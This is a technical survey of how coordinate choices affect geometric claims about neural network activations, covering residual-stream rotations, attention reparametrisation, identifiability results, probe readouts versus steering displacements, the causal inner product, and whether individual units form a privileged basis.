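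The architecture determines the minimum set of coordinate changes we have to allow. If it permits a change that leaves the network's function the same but makes a true statement about the activations false, that statement is not about the function. We therefore can't choose to allow only isometries, which preserve every angle and length, because the architecture may permit other changes too. The permitted changes depend on the place in the network, and in a transformer they differ between the residual stream and the inside of an attention head.

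### Rotating the residual stream

In many transformers, each layer applies *RMSNorm* to the residual stream before reading from it. RMSNorm divides the vector *h* by the root mean square of its entries,

*N*(*h*) = *h* / √(‖*h*‖²/*d* + *ε*),

where *d* is the number of units and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, the *gain*. Let *γ* be the list of gains, and let *Q* be any orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, with transpose *Q*ᵀ as its inverse. The following steps rotate the whole stream without changing the network's function.

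1. Absorb the gain. A weight matrix *W* that reads from the stream receives diag(*γ*)*N*(*h*), where diag(*γ*) is the matrix that applies the gains. Replace *W* with *W*diag(*γ*) and set all gains to 1. The products are the same as before. This has to come first, because a rotation mixes entries that the gains scale by different amounts.
2. Rotate everything that writes to the stream. Multiply the token embeddings and the output weights of every attention and feedforward layer by *Q*. The stream is the sum of these contributions, so *h* becomes *Qh*.
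3. Normalise. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so *N*(*Qh*) = *QN*(*h*).
4. Rotate back on reading. Replace each reading matrix *W* with *WQ*ᵀ. It now produces *WQ*ᵀ*QN*(*h*) = *WN*(*h*), exactly what it produced before.

Each layer therefore performs its internal computations, including the nonlinear steps, on the same numbers as before. So does the final readout, which uses the stream to compute scores for the next token. We can show this one layer at a time, starting from the embeddings.

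*SliceGPT* (2024), which introduced this result, uses it to compress language models by rotating the activations and then deleting rows and columns of the weight matrices. *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to rotate models so that their numbers fit into four bits. SliceGPT uses a different rotation at each layer because the signals at different layers were not aligned. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this requires an additional matrix on the path between layers, which the original architecture does not have. In an unmodified transformer, the same rotation has to apply to the whole residual stream, so it preserves the cosine between a direction at layer 3 and one at layer 10, as well as cosines within a layer.

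The shear does not pass step 3, because it stretches some vectors more than others. In the two-unit layer, all four states have a root mean square of √2, so after normalisation (with *ε* = 0) the sentiment readout is 0.71 for praise in either tense. After the shear, past praise is (2,0) and present praise is (2,2), which is longer. RMSNorm therefore divides present praise by a larger number, and the adjusted weights give 0.71 for past praise but 0.50 for present praise. Refitting the weights could correct these four states, but the readout would then be wrong for others. Only a similarity, a map that multiplies every length by the same factor, passes step 3. These rewritings therefore preserve angles in an RMSNorm residual stream but not quite absolute lengths, because doubling everything written to the stream has almost no effect after normalisation.

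Older transformers often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction (1,1,...,1), so an arbitrary rotation no longer works unless the subtraction is moved into the neighbouring weights. In our layer, the average of *s* + *t* and *s* − *t* is *s*, so subtracting it would leave (*t*, −*t*) and remove sentiment. A probe on the raw stream could still read sentiment along (1,1), but layers that take their input through the normalisation would receive none of it.

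### Queries and keys allow more

An attention head selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. It multiplies the normalised stream at the current token by a matrix *W*_Q to get a *query* *q*, and the stream at each available token by *W*_K to get a *key* *k*. The head's score for a token is the dot product *q*ᵀ*k*. The basic design uses the queries and keys only to compute these scores.

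Now take any invertible matrix Λ and replace *W*_Q with Λ*W*_Q and *W*_K with Λ⁻ᵀ*W*_K, where Λ⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. The new score is

(Λ*q*)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀ*k*) = *q*ᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀ*k* = *q*ᵀ*k*.

The shear that failed in the residual stream preserves the attention scores here, provided the keys change to match. Take two queries, (1,1) and (1,−1), and a key, (3,1). Their scores are 4 and 2. The shear turns the queries into (2,1) and (0,−1), and the matching change turns the key into (3,−2). The scores are still 6 − 2 = 4 and 0 + 2 = 2, but the cosine between the queries changes from 0 to −0.447. The residual stream does not change. Yao and colleagues conclude that no fixed inner product on query or key space can give the same answers in all equivalent networks, so a cosine between two keys is not a property of the function the network computes.

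Many current models restrict this freedom with *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which group the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A rewriting must be compatible with all those rotations. If the pairs rotate at different speeds, a rewriting can only rotate and scale each pair separately, which rules out the shear. Cosines can still change, because the scalings can differ between pairs. For example, the queries (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,−1,0) are at right angles. If we double the first pair in the queries and halve it in the keys, every score stays the same, but the queries become (2,0,1,0) and (2,0,−1,0), with a cosine of 0.6.

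KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosine similarity to one another, so two equivalent versions of a model can discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not question that the method works, but they propose a distance that avoids this problem. For two keys *k*₁ and *k*₂, it is the squared difference in score, (*q*ᵀ*k*₁ − *q*ᵀ*k*₂)², averaged over the queries that actually occur. No permitted rewriting can change this distance because it uses only scores, so the geometry of keys can be meaningful if the queries are used to define it.

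### Training gives us only one set of weights

One objection is that training returns a single set of weights, and the angles between that network's activations are facts about it, even if other weights would compute the same function. Training may also be more likely to produce some of these equivalent sets of weights than others, since common optimisers treat each coordinate separately.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angle between two directions can vary across equivalent networks. They reply that such an angle is a property of the particular weights together with the procedure that produced them, not of the function the network computes. Researchers who want to claim more should show that the angle is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they rarely do.

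A direction defined only in one model's coordinates is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring a single deployed model with a probe or applying a steering vector in the model it came from. The choice of coordinates matters more when researchers use an angle as an explanation, for example when they infer from two orthogonal directions that the network treats two concepts as independent. In key space, an equivalent network could have those directions at 60 degrees and treat the concepts the same way. Coordinates specific to one model also don't support claims about language models in general, which require some way to compare networks.

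### Comparing two networks

Philosophers had met this problem before. Paul Churchland had proposed that two people share a concept when they have corresponding points in their spaces of neural activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore doubted that it made sense to say a point in one space had the same position as a point in another, because two brains have different numbers of neurons and the axes of their spaces need not stand for the same things.

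In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared neural networks using the distances between activations instead of their positions. They trained the networks to classify colours, with different input codings and different numbers of hidden units. For each network, they listed the distances between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs, then correlated the lists from two networks. This works even when the activation spaces have different dimensions, and they found that the networks organised the colours similarly.

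The answer is good, but it assumes that distances are meaningful. It treats two networks as the same if they differ by a similarity, but not if they differ by a shear (see the table above). When we apply it to the original and rewritten versions of the two-unit layer, the six distances between the four states correlate at only 0.56, although both versions produce identical outputs. A low score can therefore mean that two networks organise the inputs differently, or only that their coordinates give different distances.

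### When equal outputs force equal representations

One can also start from the outputs and ask how much they determine. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered networks whose last step has the form

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)ᵀ*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)ᵀ*g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*′. In a language model, *f*(*x*) is the final activation vector for the text *x*, and *g*(*y*) is a learned vector for the token *y*. The theorem is that if two such networks with the same dimension *d* give the same probabilities for every input, and a *diversity condition* holds, then their representations differ only by an invertible linear map: *f*₁(*x*) = *Af*₂(*x*), with one matrix *A* for all *x*.

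The proof is short. Take two tokens, *a* and *b*. The networks agree on both probabilities, so they agree on the logarithm of their ratio, in which the sum over all outputs cancels:

(*g*₁(*a*) − *g*₁(*b*))ᵀ*f*₁(*x*) = (*g*₂(*a*) − *g*₂(*b*))ᵀ*f*₂(*x*).

Repeat this for *d* pairs of tokens, and put the *d* difference vectors of each network into the columns of matrices *L*₁ and *L*₂. The equations become *L*₁ᵀ*f*₁(*x*) = *L*₂ᵀ*f*₂(*x*). If both matrices are invertible, then

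*f*₁(*x*) = (*L*₁ᵀ)⁻¹*L*₂ᵀ*f*₂(*x*),

and the matrix in front of *f*₂(*x*) does not depend on *x*.

The diversity condition assumes that there are *d* pairs for which both matrices are invertible. This requires at least *d* + 1 possible outputs, and the differences between their vectors must span all *d* dimensions. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because a language model has far more tokens than dimensions, and randomly initialised vectors almost never all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

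A small example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose the two-unit layer is the last one and the only outputs are "good" and "bad", whose vectors differ by (1,1). The log ratio of their probabilities is *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 2*s*, which does not depend on tense. A second network that stores the product *st* where the first stores *t* has activations (*s* + *st*, *s* − *st*) and the same outputs. Its four states are those of the first network with the two complaints swapped. No linear map can make that swap, because it would have to leave both kinds of praise fixed. Tense therefore has a direction in the first network but not in the second. Adding a third token whose vector lies off the line through the other two makes the outputs depend on tense, so the two networks are no longer equivalent.

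In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the theorem that does not need the condition or equal dimensions. They subtract a fixed reference token's vector from every *g*(*y*), then isolate the part of the representation that affects the dot product *f*(*x*)ᵀ*g*(*y*). Two networks have the same outputs if and only if these parts match up to suitable invertible linear maps. The rest of the representation can be distorted in any way. The dimension of the relevant part is the same in every equivalent network, so it measures the complexity of the output distribution rather than of one model.

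Their result also turns some geometric claims into claims about behaviour. The vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often roughly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the part that matters, the two are parallel exactly when

log [*p*(easy | *x*) / *p*(easiest | *x*)] = *β* log [*p*(lucky | *x*) / *p*(luckiest | *x*)]

for every text *x*, with one constant *β* other than zero. The right-hand side mentions only probabilities, so all equivalent networks agree on whether it holds. The same goes for some linear probes. Suppose one appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and the odds of "yes" against "no" turn out to be readable by a linear probe from the activations for the text alone. If this depends only on the part that matters, it is true of all the equivalent networks or of none. This is as close as the theory comes to saying that a direction belongs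 to the function.

The result has limited application in practice. First, *f* is the whole network up to its last step, so the theorem constrains only the final representation, not earlier layers. Second, it guarantees a linear map, not necessarily a rotation, so it does not justify comparing angles. Third, it requires the networks to assign equal probabilities, which separately trained networks never do. Marconato and colleagues note that models may be unable to represent the true distribution of text exactly, in which case even perfect training would not guarantee equivalence.

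Roeder and colleagues reported that pairs of trained networks came closer to a linear relation with more data, more capacity and further training. But nearly equal outputs do not guarantee a nearly linear relation if closeness is measured by KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit by this measure and still have entirely dissimilar representations. The paper also shows that image classifiers can perform equally well with dissimilar representations. It does prove a guarantee for a stricter measure of closeness, and on synthetic data wider networks were closer by that measure and had more similar representations.

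None of these theorems shows that the shared representation matches anything in the world. Showing that requires assumptions about how the data are generated. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that each input is generated from a hidden point on a sphere, and that the points for each class are scattered around a centre. Then a classifier trained to the optimum recovers the hidden points up to a linear map. If the classifier's weight vectors must also have length one, the map must be a rotation with a common scaling, so angles become meaningful. This stronger result depends entirely on the added assumptions, and it is hard to see why ordinary text should satisfy them.

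### Nine training runs of one model

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher McCann (2026) tested how far real training runs differ. The experiments used nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512 dimensions and six layers, each trained from a different random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one version and applied it to the others. Its *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer and was negative in the second half of the network. McCann then fed the same text to the two models being compared and fitted the single rotation that best aligned their activations. After this rotation, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

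A direction's coordinates in one of these models therefore cannot be reused directly in another. The fitted rotations resembled random rotations in their distance from the identity and in their eigenvalues. Even within one training run, at the layer tested, a dictionary from step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 at step 143,000, which a rotation raised to 0.73. Without rotation, steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the outputs of the model they came from.

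McCann draws the stronger conclusion that the runs learned the same features in rotated coordinates. The evidence for this is weaker than the reconstruction scores suggest, because in a companion experiment on a tiny transformer, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the two sets of activations have the same overall shape. A better test is whether each dictionary element responds to the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between these responses from near zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is a large improvement but still far below what identical features would give. In the tiny transformer, the effects of deleting individual components in one run predicted the effects in another only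 moderately well after alignment, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

One of the preprint's results is also hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate dictionary on each model and found that their elements matched closely without any correction, with an average best cosine above 0.9 at the middle layers. If the models differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among some 4,000 elements should have a cosine below 0.2. The dictionaries may have matched because they started from the same random weights and moved little, since the experiment used only about 65,000 tokens to train and evaluate them. The cosines would then reflect the initialisation, and comparing the dictionaries' directions directly would reveal little about the models.

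## Is the direction that reveals a concept the one that changes it?

"The direction of a concept" can mean its displacement direction, which changes the concept, or its readout direction, which reveals it. For sentiment, both point along (1,1) in the original two-unit layer, so referring to a single sentiment direction was harmless. In the rewritten layer, the two directions differ.

### Two directions for sentiment

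After the shear, the activations are (2*s*, *s* − *t*), so the displacement direction for sentiment is (2, 1). But its readout is (½, 0), because sentiment is half of the first unit's activation. The angle between the two is 26.6 degrees.

| | Original layer | Rewritten layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, displacement | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Sentiment, readout | (½, ½) | (½, 0) |
| Tense, displacement | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
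| Tense, readout | (½, −½) | (½, −1) |

The difference matters when we steer. In the rewritten layer, "The film is dreadful" is (−2,0). We can turn it into praise by adding 2(2,1), which gives (2,2), the state for "The film is wonderful". If we instead move along the readout direction until the readout reaches +1, we add (4,0) and arrive at (2,0), the state for "The film was wonderful". This changes the tense as well as the sentiment, even though the probe measures sentiment perfectly.

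In general, if an invertible matrix *A* turns the activations *h* into *Ah*, a displacement *d* becomes *Ad*, while a readout *w* becomes *A*⁻ᵀ*w*, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. The readout has to change this way to give the same values as before:

(*A*⁻ᵀ*w*)ᵀ(*Ad*) = *w*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*Ad* = *w*ᵀ*d*.

So the product of a readout and a displacement is the same in all coordinates. In both columns of the table, this product is 1 when the readout and displacement belong to the same concept and 0 when they belong to different ones. The angle between a concept's readout and its displacement, however, can change with the coordinates.

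Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for computing the displacement from the readout can agree with every invertible change of coordinates. The two-unit layer shows why. If we add *s*(1,−1) to every activation vector in the original layer, half the sum of the units still equals *s*, so the sentiment readout is still (½, ½). But the sentiment displacement changes from (1,1) to (2,0). The same weights go with different displacements in the two versions, so the weights alone cannot determine which displacement is right.

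An inner product supplies the missing information. Once we fix one, each readout *w* corresponds to exactly one vector *v*, the one whose inner product with any activation vector *h* equals *w*ᵀ*h*. With the ordinary inner product, *v* is *w*. Researchers who steer with probe weights therefore assume that the ordinary inner product is correct, usually without mentioning it. Yao and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues, who steered with both probe weights and steering vectors and compared the two by cosine. The comparison makes sense if rotations and uniform scaling are the only coordinate changes we allow. Adding the probe weights themselves to the activations also assumes a particular scale, because doubling all activations doubles the steering vectors but halves the probe weights.

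### Using the covariance to convert one into the other

The data can also supply an inner product. Suppose each activation vector is *sd* plus everything else the layer encodes, and *s* is uncorrelated with everything else. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. The weights that predict *s* with the least squared error are Σ⁻¹ times the covariance between *h* and *s*, and that covariance is Var(*s*)*d*. Therefore

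*w* = Var(*s*) Σ⁻¹*d*, or equivalently *d* = Σ*w* / Var(*s*).

If the four sentence types are equally common, the rewritten layer has Σ = [[4, 2], [2, 2]], and multiplying (½, 0) by this matrix gives (2, 1), as expected. In the original layer, Σ is twice the identity matrix, which is why one vector could both reveal the concept and change it. More generally, the two directions coincide only when *d* is a principal axis of the data.

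Haufe and colleagues described this relation in 2014 for neuroimaging, where researchers decode mental states from brain recordings. It also links two common ways of finding a concept direction. The difference between the average activations of two classes estimates the displacement. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to fit a classifier, multiplies this difference by an inverse covariance matrix to get a readout.

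But the conversion returns the difference between class averages, which is not always the effect of changing the concept alone. Suppose sentiment and tense have a correlation of 0.5 in the data because most of the praise is in the past tense. In the original layer, the exact readout is still (½, ½), but the difference between averages is now (3, 1). Adding this difference raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1. To isolate the effect of sentiment, we would need pairs of sentences that differ only in sentiment, or an independent way to correct for tense.

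The direction a probe finds also depends on how the probe is fitted. Most researchers penalise the squared length of the weights, which already uses the ordinary inner product. In the rewritten layer, a penalty with coefficient 1 changes the readout from (½, 0) to (4/11, 1/11), only 12.5 degrees from the displacement, and a very large penalty makes the two directions almost identical. So steering with heavily penalised probe weights may succeed because those weights are close to a difference of averages.

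One can also change the coordinates so that the covariance becomes the identity matrix, which is called *whitening*. Readout and displacement then coincide for any concept that is uncorrelated with the rest. Cain treats whitening as a choice of metric. This seems right, because the agreement comes from coordinates we picked and so does not show that the network uses a single direction.

### The causal inner product

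Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to derive the inner product from the meaning of words. They consider the last step of a language model, where the final activation vector *f*(*x*) meets the token vectors *g*(*y*). The log odds of "queen" against "king" are

*f*(*x*)ᵀ(*g*(queen) − *g*(king)).

The difference between two token vectors acts as a readout. If the differences for pairs such as queen/king and woman/man are parallel, their common direction reads out the male/female concept. A displacement, by contrast, is a difference between two contexts, such as "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England,".

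Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English/French and male/female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English/French and English/Russian are not. A *causal inner product* is one that makes the readouts of separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that, given enough separable concepts, such an inner product converts each concept's readout into its displacement.

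To find one, they assume that learning one concept from a randomly chosen word reveals nothing about a separable concept. For example, learning that a word is French should not help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They choose words uniformly from the vocabulary instead of from running text, where French might happen to be more often about men. This leads to the formula

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*g*)⁻¹ *v*,

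where Cov(*g*) is the covariance of the token vectors. The steering vector for a concept with readout *u* is then Cov(*g*)⁻¹*u*.

We can test this on the rewritten layer with four output words, one for each combination of sentiment and tense. Each word's vector is the sum of the two readouts, each with a plus or minus sign. The inverse covariance of these vectors is [[4, 2], [2, 2]], and multiplying the sentiment readout (½, 0) by it gives the correct displacement, (2,1). But if we remove the word for past complaints, sentiment and tense become correlated in the vocabulary. The formula then gives a vector along (4,3), which moves the tense towards the present by half as much as it raises sentiment, so the method depends heavily on the assumption about random words.

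The formula gives equivalent answers for equivalent networks, since Cov(*g*) changes along with the coordinates. Using the covariance of the activations instead also gives a consistent conversion, but the two can disagree. Park and colleagues also note that their assumptions leave one free number per dimension, which they have no principle for choosing and set to 1. By their equations, however, these numbers change only the lengths of the steering vectors for the concepts that form the basis, not their directions.

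### What the experiments with LLaMA-2 tested

Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most came from a standard set of word analogies, and the rest were four pairs of languages and the contrast between common and rare words. For each concept they averaged the differences between paired words, leaving one pair out, and measured how far the omitted pair's difference extended along that average. The pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts.

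Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, and related concepts formed visible groups. In another test, the French/Spanish readout separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male/female readout did not.

Before steering, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding 0.1 times the male/female steering vector made "Queen" the most likely, and at 0.4 times the vector, "king" had dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed, as they should if the vector affects gender but not capitalisation.

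This steering result is less independent of the others than it looks, because it measures the same kind of quantity as the orthogonality test. Park and colleagues changed the final activation vector, after which the model only multiplies by token vectors. The log odds of "King" against "king" therefore change by exactly the steering strength times the causal inner product between the male/female direction and the difference of those two token vectors. Park and colleagues also computed their steering vectors from words, because suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find, so the experiment does not show that real contexts move in those directions. They leave intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to future work.

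### Would random vectors be orthogonal too?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the orthogonality is nearly automatic. Its experiments address a follow-up by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. That follow-up extends the method to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal", and uses the same whitening by the covariance of token vectors.

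Whitening makes the token vectors as orthogonal as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make them exactly orthogonal, and the relations in the follow-up would then hold for any categories. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this by sorting six tokens, the letters *a* to *f*, into invented classes called "bleggs" and "rubes". Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in *d* dimensions are still nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/√*d*, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that a finding of orthogonality means little unless the cosines are clearly below this level.

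To test the argument, they ran the follow-up's code on categories that should not behave like animals and mammals. The first set was emotions, where they expected words for joy to score below zero on the direction for sadness, but the scores were spread around zero. Another set was five nonsense categories, one of which began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. These showed the same orthogonality as the real categories, and so did concepts built from random, untrained token vectors.

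The emotion result is open to dispute, since a word can fail to express sadness without expressing its opposite. A reader of the post also questioned what the original plots could show, because their axes were computed from the plotted words. The results for nonsense categories and untrained vectors are harder to dispute, and they show that near-orthogonality after whitening is not good evidence that a model separates two concepts.

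The criticism applies to only some of Park and colleagues' results. If token vectors were random, the difference between "queen" and "king" would not tend to align with the difference between "woman" and "man", so the alignment they found is still evidence that a concept has a common readout direction. The groups of related concepts are more ambiguous. If two concepts share words, as French/German and French/Spanish do, their directions will be correlated even when all token vectors are random. But shared words do not obviously explain why capitalisation was correlated with pairs of languages that have different capitalisation rules.

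Yao and colleagues think the dispute is about which inner product justifies calling two concepts orthogonal. This matters less for steering, because a vector that changes its target concept and almost no others is useful whether or not the model represents those concepts separately. However, the vector's success does not show that the model has those concepts.

Golechha and colleagues also object that the method needs concepts that single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness and sycophancy. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Valois, Souza and colleagues address a related limitation by representing a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors, while keeping the whitened inner product. They report that, for most models, less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary are single-token words. Their approach extends the method to more words but does not solve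 the problem of orthogonality. Researchers still use the causal inner product, for example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Readouts nearly perpendicular to displacements

The angles between readout and displacement have been moderate so far, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the two can be almost perpendicular. The paper distinguishes *linear representation*, where the activation vector is a weighted sum of displacement vectors, from *linear accessibility*, where each feature also has a linear readout. For accurate readouts, each feature's readout must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' displacements, but the displacements need not be orthogonal to one another.

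A version of their construction with two features fits into four dimensions:

| | Displacement | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each readout gives 1 for its own feature's displacement and 0 for the other's, so both features are perfectly readable. Yet the cosine between a feature's displacement and its readout is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. The two features' displacements have a cosine of 0.9, so anyone who compared the displacements would probably conclude that the features were nearly the same.

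Part of this is an artefact of the small example. The activations never extend along the fourth axis, so the 3 in each readout has no effect, and a penalised probe would drop it. But even the shortest exact readout for feature 1 is 64 degrees from its displacement, because the readout has to cancel the large component that the two displacements share.

Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements remain possible when a layer stores far more features than it has units, but that bounding the lengths of the vectors rules them out. If a readout and a displacement have an inner product of 1, their cosine is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. Each vector in the table has length √10, so the cosine is 0.1. If no vector may be longer than 1, the readout and displacement must coincide, and different features must be orthogonal. Allowing small errors in the readouts relaxes both conclusions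 slightly. Length is defined here by the ordinary inner product, so the bound has to come from something that justifies using that inner product, such as a property of training.

Requiring linear readouts also reduces how much a layer can store. If at most *k* of *m* possible features are active at once, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) units are enough with an unrestricted decoding method. With linear readouts, the number of units grows roughly with *k*², though still only with the logarithm of *m*. So the fact that a concept has a displacement doesn't show that later layers can read it linearly.

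Garg and colleagues connect their result to sparse autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder weights often differ for the same dictionary element. On their account, the encoder weights are readouts and the decoder weights are displacements, so researchers who have wondered which set gives the true feature direction were wrong to assume there is only one.

### A readable concept with several displacements

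A linear probe can also read a concept perfectly even when changing that concept doesn't move the activations in a consistent direction. Suppose a two-unit layer stores (*s*, 3*st*), where *s* is sentiment (1 for praise, −1 for complaint) and *t* is tense (1 for past, −1 for present). The first unit always gives the sentiment. But going from complaint to praise moves the activations by (2, 6) in the past tense and by (2, −6) in the present, and these directions are 143 degrees apart. Adding their average, (2, 0), to the activations for "The film was dreadful" gives those for "The film is wonderful". The steering would look successful on a sentiment probe, even though it also changed the tense.

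Suppose 2 and 3 differ along one direction in handwritten digits and along an unrelated direction in photographs of fingers. One set of weights can combine both directions and score every 3 above every 2, as long as the midpoint between the scores for 2 and 3 is similar for both kinds of image. This condition is usually easy to meet in a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for this pattern in 46 image models. They studied ten concepts, including number, age and cleanliness, across visually different kinds of image. For the change from 2 to 3, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. Within each kind, they paired images of the two numbers to minimize the total distance between partners. They then measured the cosine between each pair's displacement and the average displacement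 of the other pairs, and compared it with the result for random pairs.

Across all models and concepts, 99.1% of these tests were above chance when the average displacement came from the same kind of image, but only 52.2% were when it came from a different kind. For the change from 2 to 3, the figures were 100% and 46.9%. A vision transformer trained on labelled images had cosines of 0.45 to 0.59 within each kind, but did no better than chance in 8 of the 12 comparisons across kinds. CLIP, which learns from images with captions, was above chance in all 12. Its cosines were 0.51 to 0.74 within each kind but only 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds, far too low for one shared "one more" direction.

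Some concepts transferred much better than others. The change from dog to horse was above chance in 99.3% of the tests across kinds, and the change from young to old in 94.6%, perhaps because shape and wrinkles look similar in different kinds of image. The change from dry to wet was above chance in only 18.3%. Models with more consistent directions within kinds tended to have more consistent directions across them. When directions agreed across kinds, the average displacement from one kind worked better as a classifier on another.

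The 99.1% figure is less impressive than it seems, because some agreement within a kind is expected whenever the average 2 differs from the average 3. The average displacement equals the difference between those averages, however the images are paired. The comparison across kinds is more informative, although the pairs differ in more than number. The exact cosines also depend on the ordinary inner product, and a different inner product could raise or lower them. But no invertible linear map can make nonparallel displacements parallel.

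## Are individual units special after all?

We could rotate the residual stream without changing what a network computes, but we generally couldn't do the same to activations where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. A basis is *privileged* if the architecture or training treats it differently from its rotations, so such a function privileges the unit axes.

### Swapping, rescaling and rotating before a ReLU

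ReLU sets negative values to zero. Given the activation vector (5, −5), we can change its coordinates before or after applying ReLU. If the order makes no difference, the change of coordinates is compatible with ReLU.

| Change of coordinates | Change first, then ReLU | ReLU first, then change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | (−5, 5) → (0, 5) | (5, 0) → (0, 5) |
| Double unit 1 and triple unit 2 | (10, −15) → (10, 0) | (5, 0) → (10, 0) |
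| Rotate by 53 degrees | (7, 1) → (7, 1) | (5, 0) → (3, 4) |

Swaps and positive rescalings pass this test for every vector, but rotations in general do not. Later weights can't always compensate. The vectors (8, 6) and (5, 10) go through ReLU unchanged, so they are still distinct when they reach the next layer. The same rotation turns them into (0, 10) and (−5, 10), and ReLU then maps both to (0, 10).

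This makes it useful for a network to align features with units. Suppose later layers must receive tense but not negative sentiment. If sentiment has its own unit, ReLU does this. If sentiment lies along (1,1), as in the earlier two-unit layer, ReLU also erases the tense of complaints.

But the network does not have to use this arrangement. Adding 2 to both units of that layer turns the four states into (4,2), (2,4), (2,0) and (0,2). None of these values is negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and half the sum of the units, minus 2, still gives sentiment. The code stays distributed because ReLU treats the axes specially only when an input is negative.

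### Are units easier to interpret than random directions?

In early experiments, units did not seem special. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the held-out images that most activated each unit with those that scored highest along random directions, using a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. For units and random directions alike, the top images seemed to have something in common. The digits that most activated one unit shared a round lower stroke, and the top digits for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the units were no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents, though they compared the images by eye and gave no scores.

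In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well individual units matched concepts. They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then took the area where these regions overlapped a concept's labelled regions and divided it by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

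*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) tested the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. It counted how many distinct visual concepts individual units detected. After a random rotation of the activations, the count was 80% lower, and partial rotations lowered it gradually. The rotation leaves the network's accuracy unchanged if it is undone before the next layer receives the activations. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in two networks.

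The two findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Imagine that unit 1 detects dogs and unit 2 detects the sea. A dog on grass gives (1,0), an empty sea gives (0,1), and a dog in the sea gives (1,1). The top images for the direction (1,1) are dogs in the sea, so it would look meaningful in the first experiment. With a lower threshold it also picks out dogs on grass and empty seas, so it matches neither "dog" nor "sea" well. Szegedy and colleagues noted that top images do not explain behaviour on the rest of the inputs. However, their conclusion that units are no better than random directions does not hold for the layer that Bau and colleagues tested.

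The second experiment set a low standard for a detector, an overlap of 4%, although Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds did not change how networks compared. The score also counts only concepts on their list, and counts each concept once. If many rotated directions had matched the same few concepts, the score would have fallen even if each match was good.

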